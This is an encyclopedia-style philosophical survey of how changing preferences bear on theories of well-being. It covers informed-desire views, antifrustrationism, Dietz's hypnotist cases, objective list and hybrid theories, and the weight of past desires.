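Sidgwick wanted a person's good to depend on what they would desire if they had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of the outcome. In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati both questioned whether anyone could have such a forecast for all the lives open to them. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many kisses can no longer experience one as a first kiss. Whole lives raise the same difficulty. Part of what a sheltered life is like is not knowing much about the alternatives, so an adviser who had already lived the other lives could not experience it as a sheltered person does.

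Rosati also objects to the adviser's authority. According to Kurt Norlin's 1995 review, she argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu explains Rosati's complaint that full-information theories identify a person with their current motivations, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Someone's ideals may conflict with the motivations they have now. Beaulieu replies that those ideals are among the person's motivations, so the adviser can take them into account. This seems right but incomplete, because the adviser then inherits ideals that might have been different if the person had lived differently, which brings back Bykvist's problem.

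Railton anticipated some doubts about whether the adviser's wishes are definite enough. We can often say how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires, and he suggests that a long series of small changes might take us to the fully informed self. He admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". In the case of the first kiss, the order does matter.

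Another possible reply is to require less of the ideal self. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis required it to have a perfectly accurate imagination, but not to know every truth. Someone who can no longer have a first kiss might still be able to imagine one. It is hard to know how far this reply can be taken, since experienced people may be unable to set aside what they have learned when they imagine a first experience.

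The most promising reply gives up the single viewpoint. Bykvist argues that each possible self should judge only the life it leads, and that we should then compare how strongly each one favours its own life. No one has to experience both lives, so the first-kiss problem does not arise. But this also abandons the idea that a life is better for someone because they would prefer it to the alternative if informed, and it requires us to compare the strength of attitudes across different possible selves. Sobel himself still thought in 2009 that informed-desire theories were the most plausible available, while accepting that serious objections remained unanswered. The objection to a single viewpoint also has much less force for everyday choices, such as which ice cream to buy, because people can try both options without becoming very different people.

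### Who decides what someone would want?

If people's true preferences can differ from what they say they want, others may claim to know those preferences better and interfere for people's own good. Harsanyi replies that a theory about what is good for someone does not settle what anyone may do about it. He thinks coercion is justified only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. Refusing to help is usually permissible. For example, people may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but they have no right to forcibly stop the alcoholic from drinking.

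Harsanyi also argues that informed preferences protect people from having others' values imposed on them, because the standard is still their own preferences. He says it would be inappropriate for an observer to tell Peter that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable than history if Peter does not care about such rankings. Railton adds that people learn from experience what suits them, as Lonnie might if he happened to drink 7-Up and felt better the next day. He therefore expects people to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, other things being equal.

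These answers are less reassuring when people disagree about the facts. Harsanyi admits that he can define another person's informed preferences only as those they would have if their beliefs matched the best information *he* has. By the other person's own best information, their informed preferences are the ones they already have. So when an official tells a patient what the patient would want if informed, the official is describing what the patient would want if they shared the official's beliefs. That may be harmless in Ron's case, where the medical evidence is clear, but it is more worrying when the facts are uncertain.

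Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic person's compulsion to wash their hands repeatedly. He suggests that the more pointless and incomprehensible behaviour looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance, and he says that Rawls's man who counts blades of grass certainly belongs in this category. But Rawls's description does not show that the man is misinformed, reasoning badly or acting under compulsion. If the only evidence against his preference is that other people find it pointless, Harsanyi is judging him by their preferences rather than his own.

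## The view that preferences should be satisfied but not created

Information can correct a person's desires, but it does not settle whether they would be better off with different ones. John Rawls made this point in a chapter of the 1982 collection that also included Harsanyi's. If a person's good consists in satisfied desires, he argued, people must be ready "to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever new ones promise a more satisfied life. On this view, for example, a violinist who keeps failing auditions should welcome a treatment that replaces her love of music with a love of filing, because office jobs are easier to get than seats in an orchestra.

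The political philosopher Brian Barry replied in 1989 that Rawls had assumed the less plausible version of the theory, on which the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry thought the aim was to satisfy "the wants that I actually have". The violinist wants to play in an orchestra, and coming to love filing would not satisfy that want. Barry adapted a slogan about population, that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. In his version, one can favour satisfying desires while remaining "neutral about making satisfied desires".

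Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, names the two positions. On the proactive view, a person benefits from gaining a new desire that is satisfied. On the reactive view, a person benefits only from the satisfaction of desires they already have. Both views are about direct benefits. If the violinist takes up running and it cures back pain she already wanted to be rid of, her new love of running has helped her indirectly on either view.

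Heathwood's theory is proactive, because a new satisfied desire always raises a life's total welfare. Dietz argues that this makes the theory less subjective than it looks. It treats satisfied desires much as a hedonist treats pleasure, as something good for people to have more of whether or not they care about having more.

### Should anyone want more desires?

The best-known case against the proactive view comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which she can have at once. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful. Parfit found it implausible that the drug would benefit her, but a theory that adds up satisfactions implies that it would. If each morning's desire has a strength of 5, forty years of doses add 5 × 365 × 40 = 73,000 to her total, which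 could outweigh the frustration of almost everything else she ever wanted.

Christoph Fehige gives an example that doesn't involve addiction. Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to believe that we have done Kate a favour. But the colour of the tree has nothing to do with Kate's life, so someone who counts only self-regarding preferences need not adopt the reactive view to say that she gains nothing. The drug example is a better test in this respect, since the desire for a dose is about the user's own life.

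There is also a more general argument for the reactive view. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are things for the world to fit. Someone who wrongly believes that a neighbour's car is blue does not become better informed by painting it blue. Changing one's desires to match what one can easily get may seem like the same kind of cheating. (Connie Rosati similarly holds that what is good for a person must suit that person, which is different from making the person suit it.)

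However, it seems good for people to discover things to love, as when someone introduces a friend to a hobby. A defender of the reactive view can reply that the friend already wanted to have fun, and the hobby is only a new way to have it. This reply covers many everyday cases, but it does not explain why a person who cares about hardly anything seems to be missing something.

The reply also does little to explain why an early death is bad. Dietz mentions a newborn, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, who may have no significant desires about the distant future. On the reactive view, dying now is bad for them only to the extent that living longer would have satisfied desires they already have. A newborn may therefore lose almost nothing by dying, but most people think that a newborn who dies loses a great deal.

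Defenders of the reactive view must also account for new desires that will be frustrated. Giving someone a hopeless longing seems to harm them. But if a new frustrated desire makes a life worse, it is natural to think that a new satisfied desire makes it better.

### Antifrustrationism

Fehige rejects this symmetry. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, his chapter in the collection he edited with Wessels, he argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, whereas a frustrated preference is bad. He calls this view antifrustrationism. Peter Singer compares it to a ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference only cancels that debit.

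Suppose Nora has a satisfied desire of strength 6 and a frustrated desire of strength 2. The table shows how the two methods score her life and some alternatives.

| | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfactions minus frustrations | Antifrustrationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's life as it is | 6 | 2 | +4 | −2 |
| She gains a new, satisfied desire of strength 5 | 11 | 2 | +9 | −2 |
| She gets the thing she was missing | 8 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
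| She stops wanting the thing she was missing | 6 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Nora never exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If satisfied desires count in her favour, Nora gains more from acquiring a new desire and satisfying it (+9) than from getting what she already wants (+8), which is the sort of result Rawls objected to. Under antifrustrationism, satisfying a new desire adds no value, so she has reason only to satisfy the existing desire that is frustrated.

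But antifrustrationism also implies that Nora would gain just as much by ceasing to want the missing thing as by getting it. The violinist could therefore remove her frustration by taking the treatment that ends her love of music, so a version of Rawls's objection still applies. A defender could avoid this by counting her ambition as frustrated even after she has lost it, but would then have to give weight to preferences people no longer have.

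The last row of the table shows the view's most controversial implication. Nora's life scores −2, so it is worse for her than never having existed. The same is true of much better lives. If a child's satisfied desires have a total strength of 1,000 and one desire of strength 1 is frustrated, the child's life scores +999 on the first method and −1 on the second. Even a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better than never existing. Fehige accepts this, as does the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Dietz expects most people to be more reluctant to accept it.

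Antifrustrationism can still favour having children, since the parents' wishes matter too. If a couple's desire for a child has a strength of 50, and the child's frustrations over a lifetime would come to 20, having the child produces less frustration than not having one. The view also does not generally favour killing people, since most of them badly want to go on living. More troublingly, it seems to count a newborn's death as a gain for the child, because the death frustrates few desires that the newborn already has and prevents all the frustrations that would have come later.

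The view does have an advantage when it comes to large populations. If 50,000 people each have a balance of +100, their total is 5 million, but 10 million people with a balance of +1 each have a total of 10 million. Someone who adds up satisfactions must therefore prefer the larger population, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Antifrustrationists can avoid it because they do not count the extra satisfied preferences as a gain. Philosophers have generally not thought this advantage a good enough reason to accept the view. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, a summary from a research group that works on preventing suffering, lists eight published critiques of the view and discusses how a defender could answer them.

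Fehige's view depends on frustrated desires being bad. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for people if satisfied desires are good for them, and considers two leading answers: having a desire frustrated, and getting something one is averse to. Someone who would love to see the northern lights and never does has a frustrated desire, but may not have gotten anything they were averse to. Heathwood argues that the frustration answer is more plausible than its critics think. If the aversion answer is right instead, an asymmetrical view like Fehige's could be less bleak, because a life would not get worse every time someone missed out on something they would have liked.

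Dietz objects that antifrustrationism, even if true, does not capture the idea behind the reactive view. The reactive view is meant to make a person's good depend on what that person wants, without treating satisfied desires as a good that everyone needs to accumulate. Antifrustrationism removes that objective good but adds an objective evil, frustration, which people are better off avoiding whether or not they care about doing so.

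### Two tests with a hypnotist

Dietz asks whether the reactive view can be stated less pessimistically, and proposes two principles that its supporters should want to keep. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem.

The first principle, Post-Acquisition Benefit, is that once someone has acquired a desire, satisfying it benefits them. The hypnosis may have done the woman no good, but she now wants the book, so she has a self-interested reason to buy it.

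The second principle, Bystander Benefit, concerns the time before she wants the book. Suppose a friend learns what the hypnotist is about to do and cannot prevent it. The friend can order the book today, so that it arrives once she wants it. Ordering it seems to benefit her, although she does not want it yet. According to the principle, if a bystander knows that someone will acquire a desire and makes sure now that it will be satisfied, this benefits that person.

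These principles are a problem for the reactive view because they imply that the book is good for the woman. Without the hypnotist, she would have had neither the desire nor this benefit, so it is hard to deny that the hypnotist made her better off by giving her a desire that her friend then satisfied. Antifrustrationists can deny it, because they hold that the book only saves her from a frustration that the hypnotist would otherwise have caused. Anyone else who wants to deny it has to restrict which desires count.

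### Which desires could be left out?

A theorist might exclude desires that arose in the wrong way, such as through hypnosis or an infomercial. This restriction violates Post-Acquisition Benefit, because the woman would gain nothing from the book even after she came to want it. It also leaves most of the proactive view in place, since acquiring more satisfied desires in acceptable ways would still make people better off.

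Barry's phrase about the wants a person "actually" has suggests another restriction, which is to ignore desires that are merely possible. Actualism, as philosophers call this view, judges how well off someone would be in any possible situation by the desires they have in the real one. (Rabinowicz's object interpretation makes a similar move.)

Suppose the hypnotist does give the woman the desire and then buys her the book. Since she actually wants the book, actualism implies that it benefits her. To see whether the hypnosis also benefited her, we can compare this with a case in which the hypnotist buys her the book without hypnotising her. She would not want the book in that case, but actualists judge it by her actual desires, which include wanting the book. They therefore conclude that she would have been just as well off, so the hypnosis made no difference to her well-being.

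This looks like the answer Barry wanted, but it depends on the implausible claim that the woman would have benefited from a book she had no wish to own. Dietz credits Eden Lin with a more extreme example, which shows that actualism can imply that someone would have been well off in a life where all the desires they had in that life were frustrated, as long as it satisfied the desires they have in reality. The view is also not neutral before the choice, because the hypnotist can correctly think that the woman will benefit if he goes ahead and will not if he does nothing.

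"Actually" might instead mean "now". On this reading, only desires a person has already formed count, so before the hypnosis it is false that wanting and getting the book would be good for the woman, but afterwards it is true that getting it is good for her. This satisfies Post-Acquisition Benefit but fails Bystander Benefit, because the friend has to act before the desire exists. The theory also has trouble explaining why it is good for people who do not yet care about old age to save money they will want then. And suppose someone gives up their own happiness for their children because, all things considered, that is the life they now most want. A theory that ranks lives by present desires may imply that this life is best for them and that they have sacrificed nothing. The theory also implies that judgements about how well a whole life goes can change from true to false as the person ages,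 even if the facts about the life stay the same.

Correcting people's desires does not help. If the theory counts only what an informed version of the woman's present self would endorse, it may well exclude the new desire, but only because it leaves out her future self, and it then has the same problems as any other theory limited to the present. If it also counts what her informed future self would endorse, that self already wants the book, and there is no reason to think further reflection would change her mind.

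The problem, then, is how to count a created desire for some purposes and not for others. Dietz constructs a theory that does this, which he calls Choice-relative Desire Satisfactionism. On this theory, how well off someone is can be judged only relative to a particular evaluator at a particular time. Each evaluator leaves out any desire whose existence depends on what that evaluator does at that time.

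The theory passes both tests. When the hypnotist is deciding whether to create the desire, he must not count it, so he cannot treat creating and satisfying it as a benefit. The friend cannot affect whether the woman will want the book, so the friend counts her desire and has a reason to order a copy. After the hypnosis, the hypnotist can no longer affect whether the desire exists, so he must count it too.

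The theory has severe problems. It implies, strangely, that a person could be doing well from one friend's perspective and badly from another's when both know all the same facts, merely because one has more influence over what the person wants. The theory also gives up the reactive view from every perspective except that of the person creating the desire. The friend has to regard the hypnosis as good for the woman, and so does the hypnotist looking back on it. If the woman has no control over whether he hypnotises her, even she should see it as a benefit beforehand, although the hypnotist should not. This is an odd result for a view that attracted people because it seemed to protect them from having desires imposed on them.

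Dietz suggests that population ethics might offer a better model. Johann Frick compares our reasons to make people happy with our reasons to keep promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we have made, but no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. One could say the same about desires. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an essay about Frick's account of creating people, objects that reasons of this kind are purely negative. The goal "if p, then q" is logically equivalent to "not both p and not-q", so "if she wants the book, she gets it" is equivalent to "she does not want the book without getting it". Someone with only this goal has a reason to prevent frustrated desires, but no reason to want any satisfied ones to exist. The promise model therefore seems to lead back to antifrustrationism.

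### Dorsey on prudential reasons

Dale Dorsey tries to avoid these problems by restricting reasons for action instead of well-being. In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2019), he holds that a person has a prudential reason (one concerned with their own well-being) to do something exactly when it would promote what they desire independently of doing it.

Dorsey combines this with the object view of what is good for a person. Without the hypnosis, the woman does not want *The Song of Roland*, so the book is not good for her, and she has no reason to get herself hypnotised into wanting it. Once she wants it, she has a reason to buy it. This is not odd, since people's reasons normally depend on their circumstances and on which action they are considering. If we extend the account to reasons for helping others, the friend also has a reason to order the book, because the woman will want it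 whatever the friend does.

However, Dorsey accepts that gaining new satisfied desires raises a person's overall level of well-being, so he has to say that people sometimes have prudential reason to choose what leaves them worse off. He defends this with a variant of a case from Richard Arneson. An athlete dreams of Olympic-quality achievements and will have mixed success. He could take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. His athletic life might contain satisfactions of 10 and frustrations of 7, for a total of +3, while the shuffleboard life might total +8 with no frustrations. Dorsey still thinks the athlete should refuse the pill, and that it would be a "terrible tragedy" for him to be content with shuffleboard.

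Dietz agrees that the athlete has reason to refuse, but thinks Dorsey has misread the example. The example supports Dorsey's position only if it seems both that the pill would make the athlete better off and that he has no prudential reason to take it. If taking the pill would be a terrible tragedy for him, though, it would presumably make him worse off. Dorsey could answer that the tragedy is a loss of excellence, not of well-being, as Heathwood says of the grass counter's life. But then the athlete's reason for refusing is a reason to value excellence, and it is no longer clear why that is a *prudential* reason.

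Dorsey could also stop talking about how well off people are overall and consider only what they have reason to do. Dietz replies that prudential reasons are by definition reasons concerned with a person's well-being, and that a benefit is hard to explain without saying that it makes someone better off. Giving up the idea of being well or badly off would also depart drastically from ordinary thinking.

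Dietz thinks that people attracted to the reactive view can still appeal to reasons that have nothing to do with well-being. The athlete may have a reason to be true to himself, and others have a reason to respect his autonomy by helping him with the goals he already has. But these reasons can be outweighed if changing his desires would make him much better off, and in some cases they do not apply. Suppose Parfit's drug would not interfere with anything a person already wants, and the person freely agrees to take it. If the doses would satisfy desires of the kind that count towards well-being, someone who accepts the proactive view must conclude that the person ought to take the drug.

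## The view that some things are good for people whatever they prefer

The proactive view implies that people can have good reason to take Parfit's drug, and the reactive view has trouble explaining why a newborn who dies loses very much. Some philosophers trace both problems to the assumption that a person's good depends only on what they want. The political philosopher Richard Arneson once defended this assumption. His 1989 article *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* defined welfare as the satisfaction of a person's self-interested preferences, corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning. About a decade later, he was arguing that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

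### Which desires should a child have?

One of Arneson's arguments, from *Desire Formation and Human Good*, starts from the fact that adults help to form children's desires. It concerns a parent, or a planner designing a school system, who is deciding which desires to encourage in a child and cares only about the child's own good. The child has no desires yet about careers or hobbies, so the parent cannot decide by asking what the child wants.

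Suppose a parent could raise a child to want to be a scientist, with a 60% chance of success, or to want to collect pebbles, which anyone can do. Each desire would have a strength of 10. A theory that adds up satisfactions and subtracts frustrations gives science an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and pebbles a value of +10. On this theory, the parent should raise the child to collect pebbles, and more generally should encourage whichever strong desires are easiest to satisfy.

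Most people resist this advice, which suggests that they already think some things are better to want than others. They cannot have based this ranking on the child's desires, because those desires do not exist yet.

The alternatives to adding up satisfactions do little better. Antifrustrationism scores science at −4 and pebbles at 0, so it also recommends pebbles. Other versions of the reactive view count only desires the child already has, and these give the parent little direct reason to prefer either upbringing. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, suggests handling the addictive drug by counting only global preferences, which are about all or much of one's life. People would prefer not to be addicted whether or not they took the drug, so addiction would not be good for them. But the pebble collector's global preferences would come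 from the same upbringing as the love of pebbles, and an adult collector who knows all about science may still sincerely want a life of collecting.

A desire theorist can reply that real children are not so easy to shape. They get bored and lonely, and a child who had only pebbles would soon have many frustrated desires. This is probably why the theory gives sensible advice to most parents. But the reply implies that the pebble upbringing is wrong only because it would leave the child's desires frustrated, and few parents would accept a pill that prevented this by removing the child's capacity for boredom.

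Heathwood could also reply, as in the case of the grass counter, that parents want more for their children than well-being, such as a useful life. One can partly test this reply by supposing that another scientist would make all the same discoveries a day later, so that the child's career benefits nobody else. Many parents would still choose science and say they were choosing it for the child. That makes their choice harder to explain as a concern for usefulness, though it doesn't prove them right about what well-being is.

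### Lists and hybrids

The main alternative, which Parfit calls the Objective List Theory, holds that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want the good things or want to avoid the bad ones. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, losing one's liberty and enjoying sadistic pleasure.

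Even if such a list matched everyone's informed preferences, a list theory would still differ from a desire theory in how it explains why things are good or bad for people. On a desire theory, deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, whereas under a list theory they don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why those things are good for them. For comparison, the Ten Commandments list wrong actions, while divine command theory explains what makes an action wrong. On this classification, hedonism is a list with one item. Fletcher's own list has six: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

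Hybrid theories usually hold that a thing is part of a person's well-being if and only if it is objectively good and the person engages with it in the right way, according to Woodard's *Hybrid Theories*. Robert Adams and Shelly Kagan say the right way is to enjoy it. Joseph Raz requires success in pursuing worthwhile goals, and Richard Kraut requires that people love things that are worth loving. Kraut's example of someone who loves the wrong thing is a person who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. If the icicles are worthless, knocking them down does this person no good, however badly they want to do it.

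Parfit ends by suggesting a hybrid view, on which knowledge and the desire for it may each be worth little or nothing alone but a great deal together. Hedonists often argue that knowledge without any enjoyment or desire would be worthless, and conclude that only the enjoyment matters. This assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, which Parfit's suggestion denies.

### What these theories gain when preferences change

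On a pure list theory, a change in what someone wants does not change which things are good for them. If the list includes music, the treatment that replaces the violinist's love of music with a love of filing deprives her of something good, even if she never misses it. The parent also has a straightforward reason to encourage an interest in science, because knowledge will be good for the child whatever the child ends up wanting.

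In hybrid theories, preferences matter, but only some new ones can benefit a person. Introducing a friend to a hobby benefits the friend if the hobby is worthwhile and they come to love it. Parfit's drug does not benefit its user, because the injections are not worth wanting, and Kate gains nothing from wanting a red tree near the Sydney Opera House. Hybrid theories seem to give the right answer in all three cases, which neither the proactive nor the reactive view does.

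The drawback is that, on this view, getting only one of the two ingredients does a person no good. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects with the example of Ajay, who has had some success in worthwhile pursuits. Suppose Ajay also discovers a drink to savour every night before bed, or starts having especially pleasant dreams. Surely his life is now slightly better, even though he has not achieved anything more. Hooker thinks worthwhile achievements can also benefit people who never pursued them, and even people who resent them.

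A hybrid theorist can deny that Ajay gains anything, which seems wrong to most people, or can count simple pleasures as worthwhile, which is more plausible. But if a pleasant drink is worthwhile just because Ajay enjoys it, the pleasure of knocking down icicles might be worthwhile for the same reason. Kraut could accept this, provided that the fanatic benefits from the pleasure and not from the fallen icicles.

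### Goods that leave a person cold

The most common objection to list theories is Railton's, that something can be good for a person only if they could find it at least somewhat attractive. Many philosophers include knowledge on their lists, but Henry's knowledge of insects means nothing to him.

Fletcher answers by choosing goods that already involve favourable attitudes. Nobody can have a friendship without caring about the friend, or achieve something without having aimed at it, so a person who has everything on Fletcher's list cannot be indifferent to their whole life. Fletcher leaves knowledge off the list, suggesting that when it seems to benefit someone, the benefit may really come from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, which explains why Henry gains little.

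This reply does not quite meet the objection, because a person can have the attitudes that make up a good without wanting the good itself. In Arneson's example, Samantha loves someone who loves her in return, but she accepts a Stoic view that emotional attachments make a life worse, so she neither wants the relationship nor approves of it. She finds plenty of contentment elsewhere in her life. Arneson thinks it implausible that the love has no value for her. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) defends a list theory but doubts that the example is possible, since someone who did not endorse a loving relationship in any way would not really be in one.

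In Arneson's other example, which is easier to imagine, Samantha has written an excellent poem but dismisses it because of "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" that she has never thought through. Arneson argues that such a poor reason should not cancel the value of the achievement for her. Many readers will agree that she is wrong about the poem, but it is less clear that she is wrong about her own well-being, since a poem can be excellent without doing its author any good. Arneson replies that if two lives are otherwise the same, most people would think the life with the poem is better for the person living it.

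Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that desire theories allow alienation too. In the paper's example, John is convinced that nothing can benefit him unless it brings him closer to God. Some of his ordinary desires are satisfied, but he insists that this does not benefit him. A desire theorist has to say that John is mistaken, and that he is alienated from his own good if he makes this mistake every time.

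This shows that, on any theory, people can be wrong about what is good for them. But John wants what a desire theorist says is good for him, whereas Henry does not want to know about insects. A desire theorist can therefore say that nobody is *completely* alienated from what they want. Alwood accepts this weaker claim as plausible, but points out that hedonists can say the same about pleasure. So the objection does not count against every theory that makes something good regardless of desire, and it counts most heavily against those that include things a person can have without any feeling for them, such as knowledge or, perhaps, health.

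### Why these things and not others?

List theories also have to explain what belongs on the list. Fletcher replies that "all explanation stops somewhere", and that hedonists and desire theorists have no deeper explanation of why pleasure or satisfied desire is good. To test an item, Fletcher would imagine two people whose lives contain the same goods, then give one of them more of the item. If that person seems better off, the item probably belongs on the list. The method relies on the same sort of reaction as Arneson's argument about children, so it will not persuade anyone who distrusts those reactions.

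Reichlin tries to offer more than this. He proposes that a good belongs on the list if it passes five tests:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it.
- The satisfaction it brings lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

The list of goods consists of friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. It excludes revenge because the satisfaction soon fades, but includes health even though healthy people rarely think about it. Reichlin holds that people's desires are evidence that these things are good but do not make them good.

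Preference change makes this evidence harder to interpret. Reichlin describes shy people who do not want friends, let others persuade them to try, and find that friendship improves their lives. He thinks they discovered something that was good for them all along. But a desire theorist can say that their preferences changed, or that they already wanted company and were only afraid of rejection. The tests also rely on how most people react, and it is not obvious why this should settle what is good for someone unusual. Reichlin treats stamp collecting as an achievement but excludes counting blades of grass, because he thinks a goal must have a recognisable place in human life. This requirement comes close to excluding goals just because they are unusual.

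### Who gets to use the list?

If people can be wrong about what is good for them, officials may feel entitled to correct them. Fletcher replies, as Harsanyi did about informed preferences, that a theory of what is good for people does not give anyone the right to impose it. But because interference keeps people from getting what they want, desire theorists usually have an additional reason not to interfere that list theorists may lack.

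In *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), Arneson argues that the state may sometimes override even a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. In one of his examples, a healthy young man wants to kill himself over a trivial disappointment, though he knows he would soon get over it. Arneson thinks others may stop him. He also argues that having more freedom does little harm to people who choose well but a lot to people who choose badly, who tend to be worse off already.

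Arneson would limit such interference because autonomy is itself on the list, laws are too crude to fit each person's circumstances, and publicly labelling people as bad choosers harms them. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects that he defines autonomy as pursuing goals one has adopted after reflection, so giving it so much weight makes his theory depend on people's attitudes, which it was supposed to avoid. This objection seems overstated, because a list can include one good that involves a person's attitudes without making those attitudes a condition for every other good, as Fletcher's does with friendship. The more serious worry is that autonomy is only one item, so a government that expects large enough gains in health or knowledge could always justify overriding it.

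The article proposes a compromise called conditional objectivism, which holds that a listed good benefits a person unless they would reject it after informed and careful reflection. A rejection based on Samantha's silly theory would not count. But suppose a state penalises people who live alone because it considers the nuclear family the best form of intimacy. The state could not use intimacy's place on the list to justify forcing family life on someone who has thought hard about it and still finds no value in it for themselves.

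Even a true list might be unsuitable for public use. *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* (2006) suggests that a society whose members disagree about how to live needs a standard of welfare that each of them can recognise as covering what they want for themselves. The standard should also avoid, as far as is reasonable, ranking one conception of welfare above another. An objective list clearly fails this second requirement. Arneson once argued that corrected preferences were the best way to meet both.

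### When two lives are equally worthwhile

Hybrid theories do not fully escape the problem of changing preferences either. Bykvist imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. The philosopher would come to prefer academic life in Oxford, but fiddling in Sweden. A hybrid theorist may well consider the two lives equally worthwhile and let the philosopher's preferences break the tie, but those preferences depend on which life the philosopher chooses.

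In Bykvist's marriage example, the person would prefer to be single if married and married if single, so the tie-breaker would count against whichever life they chose. An ideal self that cared only about how worthwhile each life is could not break the tie either.

Such ties may be common. Bykvist extends the point to lives whose worth cannot be compared. Lists of goods rarely specify how much friendship makes up for a loss of knowledge, and Fletcher's leaves the relative importance of its six goods open. A hybrid theory can therefore imply that the parent should choose science over pebbles, but it may have no stable answer for an adult choosing between two good careers.

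A pure list theorist can avoid the difficulty by not letting preferences break ties. But if the list includes neither pleasure nor happiness, a fiddler who came to hate fiddling might fare as well as one who loved it, which is hard to believe. Fletcher's list includes both, so a theorist who accepts it can compare how much of each the two lives would contain without asking which life the person would prefer.

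## Whether past and future preferences can outweigh present ones

Most of the theories described so far give preferences some role in how well a life goes, so they need a rule for people whose preferences change. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of Tom, who has inherited his childhood home and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister used to strongly oppose selling but now mildly favors it. If her old preference had a strength of 8 and her new one has a strength of 3, a utilitarian who counts both by strength must advise Tom to keep the house. This seems wrong, because the only person who still cares would like him to sell.

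The simplest argument against counting past preferences is that nobody can satisfy a preference that no longer exists. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this, because satisfying a preference only requires that the thing preferred comes about at the right time. Someone may want to give money to Oxfam next year even if they are too selfish to want to by then. If they do give the money, they get what they originally wanted, however they feel about it then.

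A second reply is to count only the pleasure people feel when they get what they want. Tom's sister would feel no pleasure if he kept the house, so her old preference would not count. But this would also exclude many preferences people still have, such as the deceived husband's wish for a faithful wife. Also, anyone who values this sort of pleasure has no obvious reason to ignore pleasures that don't come from satisfied preferences, and counting those means giving up pure preference utilitarianism.

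Counting all satisfaction, felt or not, has stranger results. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a choice between two worlds, only one of which can go on existing. In the first, living beings have the experiences they want. In the second, everyone has died, but the things they wanted to exist after their deaths do exist. On this view, the second world is the better one to keep if the dead wanted those things strongly enough.

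A compromise would be to count past preferences only when they do not compete with present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that if satisfying a preference is good in itself, the value of satisfying it cannot depend on whether other preferences compete with it. A non-utilitarian could treat the compromise as a rule about how to act rather than a claim about the value of satisfying preferences. Preference utilitarians cannot do this, because they derive how people should act from the value of outcomes.

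### Desires that people have lost

Some past desires, like the diner's wish for dessert, raise no problem because people wanted the thing only on condition that they would still want it later. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thinks this condition is natural for desires whose fulfilment people expect to enjoy. Other desires are unconditional. Suppose that for fifty years a man's two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours, and he makes regular payments to a fund for the city. Then a new passion replaces these desires. If all his desires count equally no matter when he has them, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, his fifty years of caring about Venice may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. If so, it would be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never want to pay again.

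Perhaps a person can ignore desires that he lost by changing his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible, but people lose many desires without any such change. In one of his examples, from the age of 7 to 24 Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not the desire would last. He never decided that poetry was less worthwhile, but he no longer wants to write it. Most people would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to write poems.

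Dismissing such desires comes at a cost. Someone who ignores the wish to be a poet *because it is past* has conceded that it matters when a person has a desire. Parfit argues that it is then hard to explain why people must give their future desires, which they don't have now either, the same weight as their present ones. (Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, has some doubts about Parfit's case for thinking that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about.)

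Hare's requirement of prudence also excludes the old desires, because it counts only preferences about the time at which they are held (now-for-now and then-for-then preferences). Tom's sister's preference against selling was about a later time, so it does not count and Tom can sell. But the requirement also excludes a person's wish about their own funeral, and they will have no preference at that time to replace it. Hajdin notes that Hare thought he could avoid such unwelcome consequences, but only with additional manoeuvres.

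### When does a satisfied desire benefit someone?

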